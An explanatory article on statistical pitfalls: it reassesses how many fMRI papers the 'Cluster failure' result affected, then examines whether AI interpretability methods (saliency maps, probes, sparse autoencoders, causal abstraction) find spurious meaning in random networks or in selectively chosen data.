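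Nichols rounded the last two results to 15,000 and 3,500. The 3,500 papers with the lenient threshold make up about 9 per cent of the literature, or 11 per cent of papers with original data. He had expected a higher number, but had not realised how many papers never corrected for multiple comparisons. By the same arithmetic, about 13,000 papers (32,000 × 0.41) made no correction. The problem with cluster tests did not affect these papers, because they used no corrected test, but their false positive rates were probably higher than those of papers that used cluster tests.

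Whether 3,500 is right depends on what counts as being called into question. Cluster inference at the stricter threshold of 0.001 also produced more than 5 per cent false positives in nearly every setting, though the excess was much smaller. Nichols used this to defend the original sentence, since cluster inference was the field's dominant method. Including papers that used the stricter threshold brings the total to 15,000, which is still well short of 40,000.

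### How fragile are the inputs?

Nichols called the estimate "rough-and-ready", and the input most open to doubt is 0.59, the share of papers that Carp found reported a correction. Woo and colleagues found 94 per cent, but they looked only at leading journals. Using 0.94 instead raises the estimated number of papers with the lenient threshold from about 3,600 to 5,700, and cuts the number with no correction from 13,000 to about 1,900. The true figures probably lie in between, because most papers do not appear in leading journals and Carp may have missed some corrections.

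The 0.79 has the opposite problem. It comes from leading journals, but only 53 per cent of papers in Carp's broader sample used cluster inference, according to Yeung. Using 0.53 instead lowers the estimate to about 2,400.

The 0.24 comes from a sample of 480 papers, and sampling error alone means the number of papers called into question could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 4,100. The fraction also depends heavily on which software researchers used, because FSL users mostly kept its lenient default setting. FSL was used in 14 per cent of the sample but in 20 per cent of the papers from 2017 that Yeung surveyed, so 0.24, which comes from leading journals in 2010 and 2011, may be too low for the literature as a whole.

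In 2018, Eklund and colleagues redid the estimate with a narrower search, limited to human studies that mentioned the brain and excluding systematic reviews. This changed the starting number to about 23,000 papers, of which they estimated that 2,573 had used the lenient threshold. This time they did not remove papers with no original data. Removing them lowers the estimate to about 2,060.

The proportion of studies affected is more stable than the count because it doesn't depend on the size of the literature. It is about 11 per cent of papers with original data in both calculations, and Eklund and colleagues settled on "at least 10%". It would be higher if we counted only studies that map activity during a task, the kind the finding concerns. In Yeung's survey, 72 of 388 such papers, or 19 per cent, used a threshold of 0.01 or looser.

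None of these calculations subtracts the papers that used a permutation test, which were few.

### What a 70 per cent error rate means

The other number in the headlines, 70 per cent, came from a single combination of settings: scans from Oulu, one group of 40 people, FSL's ordinary method, light smoothing and a threshold of 0.01. Robert Cox and colleagues on the AFNI team objected to leading with the worst case. In a letter to the journal, *FMRI clustering and false-positive rates* (2017), they said that most tests in the paper's main charts had error rates of 20 to 40 per cent at a threshold of 0.01 and 5 to 15 per cent at 0.001, and called the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist". Eklund and colleagues replied that they had wanted to show how severe the problem could be, but agreed that the figure had given too pessimistic a view.

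The false-positive rate is also easy to mistake for the share of published findings that are false, which depends on how many real clusters the studies find alongside the false ones.

If false clusters occur independently, an error rate of 70 per cent corresponds to an average of 1.2 false clusters per study (1 − e^(−1.2) is about 0.70), a rate of 20 per cent to 0.22, and a rate of 5 per cent to 0.05. The table shows the share of reported clusters that would be false if every study also detected a given number of real ones.

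| Real clusters found per study | Error rate 5% | Error rate 20% | Error rate 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 5% | 18% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2% | 11% |

A task that strongly engages ten regions produces a mostly accurate map even with the worst error rate in the paper. Nobody knows how many published studies fall in each row of this table, so we cannot convert the 70 per cent into a number of false findings.

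### Which findings would survive?

Nichols answered "It depends" to the question of whether 3,500 papers were wrong. A biased p-value probably doesn't change the conclusion if the effect is very strong, but if the effect is weak, the result may be consistent with noise.

The invented brain from the previous section shows why. With a threshold of 0.01, the standard formula gives a cluster of 300 voxels a corrected p-value of about 0.03, and a cluster of 1,000 voxels a p-value of about 0.000002. Both count as significant. In the four real experiments, switching to the permutation test typically raised p-values at this threshold 10 to 100 times, and almost 1,000 times at the extreme. Multiplying the smaller cluster's p-value by just 10 gives 0.3, which is nowhere near significant. Multiplying the larger cluster's by 1,000 gives 0.002, and it survives. (The real comparisons left out clusters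 with p-values below 0.0001, so applying the same factors to a very large cluster is an extrapolation.)

Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada looked for a practical cut-off in *Reevaluating "cluster failure" in fMRI* (2017). They used a permutation test to give each cluster a new p-value in task data that Eklund and colleagues had used, then checked which clusters passed with the false discovery rate controlled at 5 per cent. Nearly all the clusters found with a threshold of 0.001 passed. With a threshold of 0.01, only those whose original corrected p-value was below 0.00001 passed reliably.

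This is reassuring about the larger group of papers, which used the stricter threshold. But controlling the false discovery rate is more lenient than the familywise control those papers claimed, and the result comes from a few experiments. Eklund and colleagues warned that the cut-off would probably change with the software, type of scan, amount of smoothing and number of people.

A finding that loses its significance may still be true. In 2018, Eklund and colleagues listed the possibilities for a result obtained with the lenient threshold. The effect may be real and strong enough to survive a better test, real but too weak to survive one, absent altogether, or absent in the people sampled but present in another population. They advised the most scepticism towards uncorrected results, and a great deal towards lenient-threshold clusters that only just reached significance.

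To improve on this estimate, someone would have to reanalyse the original scans, or at least apply a new threshold to the full statistical map. For most papers, neither the scans nor the map is available. Nichols complained that for 25 years the field had published only pictures of its maps and tables of their peaks, while geneticists routinely shared the result for every gene they tested. So we can use the literature to estimate how many papers used a bad method, but not to count how many reached a wrong conclusion.

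### The correction

Eklund and colleagues asked PNAS, the journal that had published the paper, to change two sentences. It first declined, saying that they were correcting an interpretation, not a fact, so Nichols posted the changes on a public comment site. The journal's distinction was questionable. About 8,000 of the 40,000 papers contained no original data, so a flaw in data analysis could not invalidate them. By 19 July, PNAS had reversed its decision.

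*Correction for "Cluster failure"* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) replaced "some 40,000 fMRI studies" with "a number of fMRI studies" and narrowed the predicted impact from "neuroimaging results" to "weakly significant neuroimaging results". It also removed the 40,000 figure from a second sentence, which now said that researchers were unlikely to be able to redo the problematic analyses because of "lamentable archiving and data-sharing practices". The correction is accurate but gives no replacement number. The 3,500 estimate is in the blog post.

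Some reporters picked up the new figure, but the old one kept circulating. Scientific American's *After Another Statistical Speed Bump, Is the Science of fMRI Learning from Its Mistakes?* said that Nichols now put the number at roughly 3,500. In December 2016, four months after the correction, *fMRI clusterf* (2016), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, quoted the original summary, including the 40,000 figure. That October, Nichols and Cyril Pernet, a researcher at Edinburgh, had argued in The Guardian that the reality was more nuanced than the headlines. Edinburgh Imaging's *Is fMRI reliable?* (2016), a notice promoting their article, still told readers that the study "claims the technique irretrievably flawed", which it never did. These scattered examples don't show how many people still believed the larger number.

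The neuroscientists Emery Brown and Marlene Behrmann wrote in *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data* (2017) that the overstatements and the press attention had cast doubt on fMRI itself and "possibly even caused damage" to cognitive neuroscience. They offered no evidence of damage beyond the headlines. They accepted that researchers had not always established that their methods were valid, and that user-friendly software did not excuse scientists from checking their results.

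### Did researchers change their methods?

Yeung's survey comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. In his sample of papers from 2017, 53 per cent of those using cluster inference either set a threshold looser than 0.001 or did not report one. He put the figure at about 61 per cent for the papers from 2010 and 2011 that Woo and colleagues had surveyed, but concluded that practice had not really changed. Among FSL users, 23 per cent used a threshold of 0.001 or stricter, compared with 20 per cent before, and few researchers used permutation tests, whatever their software.

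Even the small improvement is doubtful. Among papers that reported a threshold, 49 per cent of Yeung's used one looser than 0.001, compared with 41 per cent in the detailed counts that Woo and colleagues supplied to Nichols. The difference may only reflect the choice of journals, since Woo and colleagues drew on seven leading ones and Yeung's papers came from 125.

The survey also came too soon to be a fair test, because Yeung collected his papers in July 2017, a year after *Cluster failure* appeared, and many of the researchers must have run their analyses before they could have read it. Later evidence is thinner. Yeung's count of articles citing Lieberman and Cunningham shows that some researchers were still using the 2009 paper to justify their thresholds in 2019–2022, but it is weak evidence of how common lenient thresholds were in the field as a whole.

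## Do interpretability methods find meaning in untrained networks?

Eklund and colleagues measured how often brain-imaging software reported false effects by running it on scans with no effect to find. Interpretability researchers can run a similar test by keeping a network's design, replacing its weights with random numbers, and repeating their usual analysis. The randomized network serves as a *null model*. It has learned nothing, so if a method describes it in the same terms as the trained network, the method is probably not detecting the results of learning.

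*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists methods of nearly every kind that have produced plausible explanations of random networks, including saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits. The paper uses "dead salmon" narrowly, to mean a full analysis that returns an explanation of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. But the tests it lists randomise different things, and the meaning of a positive result depends on what was randomised.

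### Saliency maps that barely changed

The best-known early test concerned saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a classifier's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, from the output back towards the image. At each step they compared the new saliency map with the original. Random weights ruin the classifier's answers, so a map that explains those answers should change a lot.

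Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of trained networks and checked whether saliency maps changed. The basic kind of map did, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant that draws sharper pictures, gave almost the same map after they randomised the upper layers. Its maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects in the photograph, and a simple edge detector, which has learned nothing, draws similar pictures. In another test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, and some methods drew much the same map as for a network trained on the correct labels.

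If a map stays the same whatever the weights are, it can't explain what the network learned. But a map that changes with the weights may still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe can score well even if the network has learned nothing, because the probe itself learns. If it has enough weights, it can memorise its training examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, to test whether a language model represents parts of speech. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only learn them by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined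 a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on the random labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 5 points, so its 97 per cent is weak evidence about the network. A simpler probe that scored 96 and 70 would have a selectivity of 26 points. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, and found that popular probes were not selective. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second, but those on the second were considerably more selective, so the choice of measure affected which layer seemed to represent grammar better.

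A control task keeps the trained network but randomises the labels the probe has to predict. It shows how much of the probe's score could have come from memorising, but not whether training put the information in the network. Testing that requires running the probe on a randomised network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that studies from 2018 and 2019 had already found that probes recover linguistic information from randomised networks with surprisingly high accuracy.

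### A random network that detects sentiment

The paper's own demonstration, the untrained copy of BERT that read 300 sentences from film reviews, contains two different errors.

One problem is that the coloured grid of correlations is not corrected for multiple comparisons, the error that the dead salmon study demonstrated. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.113 in either direction is enough to colour a cell, although it accounts for only about 1.3 per cent of the variation. One cell in twenty should reach that threshold by chance. The researchers left out the correction on purpose, to copy the original study, and they do not expect these correlations to remain significant with it.

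The other error is in the probe, which predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove this error. The researchers tested the probe on sentences it was not trained on, so chance matches in the training sentences would not have helped it. The random network does carry information about sentiment.

BERT begins by looking up a list of 768 numbers, called an *embedding*, for each token. In an untrained copy the numbers are random, but "terrible" gets the same ones every time it appears. When the researchers average over a sentence's tokens, the word "terrible" shifts the average in a consistent direction, and the probe can learn that this shift goes with negative reviews. The random layers above the embeddings scramble this information without destroying it. So the probe learns which words appear in bad reviews, and the network contributes only a consistent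 code for each word.

The comparison with the salmon is misleading here because the salmon's scan contained no information about the photographs, so any response in it was false. A random network's activations depend on every word it reads, so a probe can correctly detect sentiment in them, but this doesn't show that the network has learned to represent sentiment. To support that conclusion, a probe on the trained network has to beat probes on random networks, which is harder than beating chance.

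### A p-value from random networks

The paper's appendix turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher runs the method on the trained network and records a score, such as the probe's accuracy. Then the researcher makes *B* random networks with the same design, runs the same method on each, and records those scores too. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (*B* + 1)

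If 3 of 20 random networks match or beat the trained network, for example, the p-value is 4/21, or 0.19.

The 1 counts the trained network as one of the group. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest among the 21 networks. Without the 1, beating all 20 random networks would give a p-value of zero, which 20 comparisons can't justify. Permutation tests in brain imaging have the same structure, with reshuffled data in place of random networks.

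With 20 random networks, the lowest p-value the formula can give is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, even if the trained network scores far higher than all of them. If one random network scores at least as high as the trained network, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095.

This becomes a problem when researchers test many places in the network. BERT has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each layer to 0.05/12, about 0.0042. With *B* random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so reaching that threshold takes at least 239 of them. The December 2025 preprint used 20, too few for any layer to pass, whatever it had learned. A revised version uses 100, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.0099, still more than twice the corrected threshold.

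| Random networks | Lowest possible p-value | Enough for one test at 0.05? | Enough for 12 layers with Bonferroni? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.050 | yes | no |
| 20 | 0.048 | yes | no |
| 100 | 0.0099 | yes | no |
| 239 | 0.0042 | yes | yes |

Researchers can avoid training hundreds of probes by changing how they correct for testing multiple layers. They can record the highest score that each of the 20 random networks reaches at any layer, then compare each layer of the trained network with those 20 scores. If training made no difference, the chance that any trained layer beats all 20 would be at most 1 in 21. A layer that does so has a p-value of 0.048, already corrected for testing multiple layers. The permutation test for brain clusters uses the same method when it records the largest cluster from each shuffle.

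Controlling the false discovery rate also helps, though the smallest possible p-value still matters. With 20 random networks, that value is 0.048, which is within the Benjamini–Hochberg limit only at the last rank, so the procedure would accept either all 12 layers or none. With 100 random networks, it could accept results if at least three layers beat every random network.

Dead-salmon artefacts can remain even if the null model randomises all the weights, although the paper claims they cannot. The test limits false positives to about 5 per cent for each comparison. If a researcher tested 12 independent layers of a random network against 20 other random networks without correcting for multiple comparisons, there would be a 44 per cent chance that at least one layer would pass. Layers of the same network are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but it isn't zero.

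### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks.

Researchers trained sentiment probes on each layer of BERT and of 20 copies with random weights, using 1,000 film-review sentences. The probes on every layer of the trained BERT were much more accurate than random guessing. In their preprint, no layer's accuracy was statistically distinguishable from that of the random networks, although the gap grew in the later layers.

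The test may have been too weak to detect whether BERT had learned sentiment. A probe on 768 activations has 769 weights to fit, and ten-fold cross-validation trains it on 900 of the 1,000 sentences at a time, so it had barely more examples than weights. Unless it is regularized, such a probe fits a lot of noise, which lowers the scores and makes the trained and random networks harder to tell apart. The gap between the two networks grows in later layers, as we would expect if BERT had learned something that the test could not confirm.

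The test on parts of speech used 500 sentences and one probe per layer. The trained network scored highest in its middle layers, as earlier studies had found. The effects were large compared with always guessing the most common label, but much smaller compared with the random networks, and only the middle layers still stood out. With 20 random networks, no layer could have passed a Bonferroni correction, so this result can't have included one. But it does show that the test can distinguish a trained network from a random one.

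The third task tested whether a language model contains a rough map of the world. The researchers ran place names through Pythia-160M, a small language model, and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They measured success with R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for. This time they randomised only the layers above the embeddings and kept the learned embeddings.

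In the revised version, the embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. (The preprint gave 0.12 for the embeddings but still described the change to 0.38 as a decrease.) So most of what one might interpret from a probe as the model's map of the world was already in the embeddings. This is plausible because a place's name often indicates its region, and training gives similar embeddings to name fragments that occur in similar texts. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the preprint reported a difference of about 25 standard deviations.

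Comparing a trained network with 20 random ones cannot give a p-value below 0.048, even if the gap is 25 standard deviations, because the minimum depends only on the number of random networks. The gap in standard deviations is also a poor guide to importance, because random networks can score so similarly that even a slight improvement is many standard deviations. Here the trained layers made a real contribution, but a modest one compared with what was already in the embeddings.

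*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which is on the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is mainly an argument about how the field should work. Its experiments cover three tasks on two small models. They illustrate the test but do not show how many published probing results would fail it.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders have had the most thorough test of this kind. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the Pythia family of language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four alternatives:

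- a copy with random numbers for every weight, matching the average and spread of the trained weights
- the same, but with the learned embeddings kept
- the model's actual weights before training began
- a control that kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, so that even the same word never looked the same twice

For each autoencoder, they picked 100 features at random and gave a language model examples of the text that activated each one. The model wrote a short description of the feature. It was then given more examples with certain words marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked words activated the feature. A good description leads to accurate judgements. Researchers call the accuracy of these judgements an *auto-interpretability score*, and often use it as evidence that an autoencoder has found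 meaningful features.

For the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random ones overlapped across many layers. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower, which fits an earlier result for networks with a single layer. The gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew.

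The control scored close to chance. It is the nearest equivalent to scanning the dead salmon, because it is the only version in which the activations have no consistent connection to the words. So the scoring method does not find meaning in noise. The patterns it found in the random networks were real and came from the text.

Many features in the random networks respond to only one word, which helps explain why these networks score so well. A description such as "the word 'however'" is easy to write and predicts the feature's activity almost perfectly, so it earns a high score, even though recognising a particular word takes no learning. Heap and colleagues used *entropy* to measure how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to 16 different tokens has an entropy of 4 bits.

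Entropy did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained networks it rose from layer to layer, which suggests that later features respond to something more general than particular words. In the random networks it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, because the noise control had the highest entropy even though its features were meaningless. But the combination of high entropy and a good auto-interpretability score is at least harder for a random network to produce.

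Heap and colleagues suggested two reasons why autoencoders work on random networks. One is that language already has the *sparse* structure that autoencoders are designed to find, because any sentence uses only a few of a language's words. Suppose an activation is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of numbers with only a few non-zero entries and *D* is a matrix whose columns are directions. If a random layer multiplies *x* by a matrix *W*, the result is *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but not *z*, so an autoencoder can still find it. Real layers also apply a non-linear step, but in small simulations the sparse structure survived that too.

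The other possibility is that random networks make their inputs look sparser than they are. When the researchers passed various data, including the embeddings of real words, through a small random network, autoencoders needed fewer active features to describe the output than to describe the input equally accurately. The researchers did not establish which explanation matters more in a full-sized language model.

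The study covers one family of models and one collection of text, and a single language model wrote and judged the descriptions. Other kinds of data may give different results. Heap and colleagues cite work on networks trained on chess games, where autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest this is because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, does not correspond to a rare symbol in the input, unlike a useful word.

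The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title faults the scores, which is closer to what the experiments support. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

### Random features on a trained network

Testing a method on a random network shows whether the method's score depends on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the score depends on what the autoencoder learned, by keeping the trained language models and randomising parts of the autoencoder.

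An autoencoder has an *encoder*, which decides which features are active for a given activation, and a *decoder*, which holds a direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the activation. Korznikov and colleagues tested three variants. In one they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, in another they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, and in the third they started the decoder's directions at random and let them move only a limited distance. In each case the other half of the autoencoder trained as usual. They used activations from the middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, and repeated the work on a later layer and on a larger model from Meta.

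They then ran four standard tests. One measured how much of the variation in the activations the autoencoder reproduced, and another computed an auto-interpretability score. A third picked the single feature that best matched a concept, such as the language of a text, and checked how well it predicted that concept. The last tested whether editing features could change one fact without changing others, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

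In the paper's summary figures, the random baselines score about the same as the trained autoencoders: 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for finding concepts, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing. The individual results are more mixed.

| Test | Fully trained | Decoder can move a little | Decoder fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
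| Finding a concept with one feature | 0.70 | within 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

(The rows use different types of autoencoder and different numbers of active features, so they are comparable across but not down.)

The softer version does best, but its directions are not really random. They must keep a *cosine similarity* of at least 0.8 with their starting values, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction that it began at a right angle to. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space used here typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and even the best match among 73,728 random directions, one for each of the autoencoder's features, would probably be around 0.09. The softer version therefore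 has plenty of room to learn, and its success is weak evidence that random directions are enough.

The strictly random versions are a better test, and they did worse at reproducing the activations and editing facts. With the encoder fixed, only about 30 per cent of features had interpretability scores above 0.7. But the random decoder did as well as the trained autoencoder at finding a concept with one feature. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to chance, since a few of the tens of thousands of features searched will happen to match a concept.

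They also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They made 3,200 feature directions, combined about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover the directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real language, the autoencoders reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three almost none.

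Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features that produced the data. The artificial data is simpler than real activations because its features are independent. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder, which is plausible but not certain. They present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, and say that there would be better evidence for an autoencoder if it clearly beat the random baselines.

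Baselines of this kind also take a lot of computation. Each autoencoder in the study took about 12 hours to train on a high-end graphics processor. Training the 239 needed for a Bonferroni correction over 12 tests would take about four months on one processor. A study of probes on a small model could run its random-network baselines much faster.

### Causal tests on random networks

Probes and autoencoders only observe a network. Methods that change its activations and measure the effect on its output might reasonably be expected to give better results. One of the most demanding of these is *causal abstraction*, which tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

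Suppose the algorithm adds *a* and *b*, stores the total, and then adds *c*. The researcher proposes that some part of the network's activations holds the stored total. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 5, then on 3, 4 and 0, and copies that part of the activations from the second run into the first. If the proposal is right, the network should now answer 12, because it is adding 5 to a stored total of 7. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

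The researcher must also say how the stored total corresponds to the activations. In the simplest case it corresponds to a single neuron, and a common choice is a set of directions that a linear calculation can find. But the definition of causal abstraction allows any correspondence, however complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the correspondence can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions.

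They also showed this in practice, using language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The models could not do the task, but the interchange-intervention accuracy was still 100 per cent for an algorithm that can.

This works because the correspondence is a trained neural network. As long as different sentences produce different activations, it can learn to identify the input sentence from the activations, run the algorithm, and convert the result back into activations that lead to the predicted output. The swap then succeeds even though the correspondence, rather than the model, is running the algorithm. Probes that memorise have the same problem, but many researchers had thought this method was safer because it intervenes on the model.

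Sutter and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to studies that allow only linear correspondences, which are much less able to create a match that isn't in the network. But those studies assume that the network stores its variables linearly. If it doesn't, a linear search may miss an algorithm the network does use. Researchers have no agreed rule for how complex a correspondence to allow.

### What each null model can rule out

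A good score on a null model removes a reason to believe a claim, but it does not show that the claim is false. Which claim it affects depends on what the researchers randomised. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the rotation test in the table, and the other tests appear in the experiments above.

| What is random | If the method still scores as well, the score is no evidence that… | …but it may still be true that |
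|---|---|---|
| All the network's weights | training produced the pattern | the activations carry the information |
| The layers, but not the embeddings | the layers added the information | the embeddings learned it |
| Each occurrence of each token | the pattern reflects the text | the trained network responds to real text |
| The labels a probe learns | the probe reads the property from the network | the network represents the property |
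| The axes of the activations (a random rotation) | particular neurons have particular roles | a direction across many neurons has that role |
| The autoencoder's directions | the autoencoder found the network's own features | the network has such features |

Some of these tests are useless for some claims. A random rotation of a layer's activations mixes the neurons together but preserves every distance and angle, so a linear probe can do equally well before and after it. The rotation can therefore test the claim that neuron 512 detects sarcasm, but not the claim that sarcasm is linearly readable from the layer.

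A random version of a network can also be made in different ways. Heap and colleagues found that networks with newly randomised weights looked more like the trained network than the network with its real starting weights did. They thought this was probably because training changes the overall size of the weights, and they had matched their random weights to the trained ones in size. Comparing the trained network only with its starting weights would therefore mix what the network learned with a change of scale, and might make the method look better than it is.

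A probe for an easily detected property may also do as well on a random network as on a trained one, or better, even if only the trained network uses the property. Random layers pass on much of the information in the input, while training may lead a network to discard what it doesn't need. Testing whether a network uses the information requires an intervention, and Sutter and colleagues' result means that the intervention needs a null model too.

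Beating random networks is also an easy test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. Few people doubt that a trained language model differs from a random one, so with enough data and enough random networks, almost any score will show a significant difference. As with correlations in brain imaging, the size of the difference matters more than its p-value. An R² of 0.45 for place names suggests a map of the world if the baseline is guessing, but the random layers reach 0.38.

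## Are interpretability claims tested on the data that suggested them?

Finding a stronger result in a trained network than in random ones shows that training made a difference, but it does not rule out the error behind the brain–personality correlations, in which researchers chose voxels for their high correlations and then reported those same correlations. An interpretability researcher can make the same mistake by searching a trained network for the feature, layer or circuit that best fits a set of prompts, then reporting how well it fits those prompts.

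### Finding a feature for a coin toss

*DECODE* (2026), a study of how automatic descriptions of features go wrong, uses a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Suppose a researcher runs 100 prompts through a network like this, tosses a coin for each prompt, and looks for the feature whose activation best predicts heads, even though no feature can really predict a coin toss.

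Among 16,384 features, we should expect one to reach a two-sided p-value of 1/16,384, or about 0.00006, by chance. A normal distribution puts that p-value about 4.0 standard deviations from zero. To turn a distance of *z* standard deviations into a correlation across *n* prompts, statisticians use

r = tanh(z / √(n − 3))

With 100 prompts, that is tanh(4.0 / 9.85), or about 0.39. Averaging the ten best features, after reversing the sign of any that predict tails, raises the correlation to about 0.77, for the same reason that averaging the selected voxels raised the brain correlations.

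If the researcher runs 100 new prompts and tosses the coin again, the chosen feature's correlation will be zero on average and will fall between −0.20 and 0.20 19 times in 20. The average of the ten best features will also have a correlation of zero on average.

| Prompts | Best of 16,384 noise features | Same feature on as many new prompts (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.65 | −0.36 to 0.36 |
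| 100 | 0.39 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.02 |

The noise also hides real effects. If one of the features truly correlated with the label at 0.3, a search using 100 prompts would rank it first only about one time in seven, and would otherwise rank a noise feature above it.

These figures assume that the features are independent and their activations follow a bell curve. Real features are inactive on most text, so many of them would never activate in 100 prompts, and the best match found by chance would be somewhat different.

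### Labels written from the strongest examples

When researchers name a neuron or feature from the passages that activate it most, they select the text rather than the feature, so the label describes only the selected text.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how misleading this can be. They gave BERT 624,712 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten from each collection that most activated a given neuron in its last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia reported events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Looking at only one collection would have given a clear but wrong idea of the neuron.

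They then asked people to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were the strongest examples or a random ten. Two people judged each set. Both found a pattern in the strongest examples for 20 of 25 neurons and for 27 of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, but they did so for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. A coherent set of top examples is therefore no sign that a neuron is special, because arbitrary directions produce one about as often.

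Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are often close together and share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the sentences at the far end change with the collection.

Some patterns did appear in all four collections. For 915 common tokens, the researchers checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. In any one collection, this was true of 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs held in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce in all four.

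One response has been to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its prompts from the Pile, a large mixture of datasets, and reported that each neuron's top prompts came from at least two of them. It acknowledged that the illusion could still occur if a neuron were most active in only one kind of text.

Another response is to test how well a feature's label predicts where the feature will be active, as an auto-interpretability score does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested 300 descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL that had already scored at least 0.8, meaning that predictions based on the description correlated at 0.8 or more with the real activations. On new sentences, the descriptions had an average F1 score of 0.56. (F1 combines the share of predicted activations that happen with the share of real activations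 that the description predicts, and a perfect description scores 1.) Descriptions paired with the wrong neurons scored 0.00, so the descriptions did contain information. The correlation and F1 scales differ, so the gap between 0.8 and 0.56 doesn't measure the decline. Some decline was also likely because the paper selected descriptions with high scores.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that descriptions scored significantly better when the model writing them was given examples from a feature's whole range of activation, not only the strongest. Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, so a description based on the ten strongest examples can miss most of what the feature responds to.

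A good test keeps the writing of a feature's description separate from the scoring. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses different articles for writing and scoring, and one language model scores the descriptions that another wrote. It also includes hard cases in which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) checked its description of a feature on only 24 held-out cases and found a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and real activity. With so few cases, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.85. Eight of the 24 were chosen for their strong activations, which probably raised the measured correlation.

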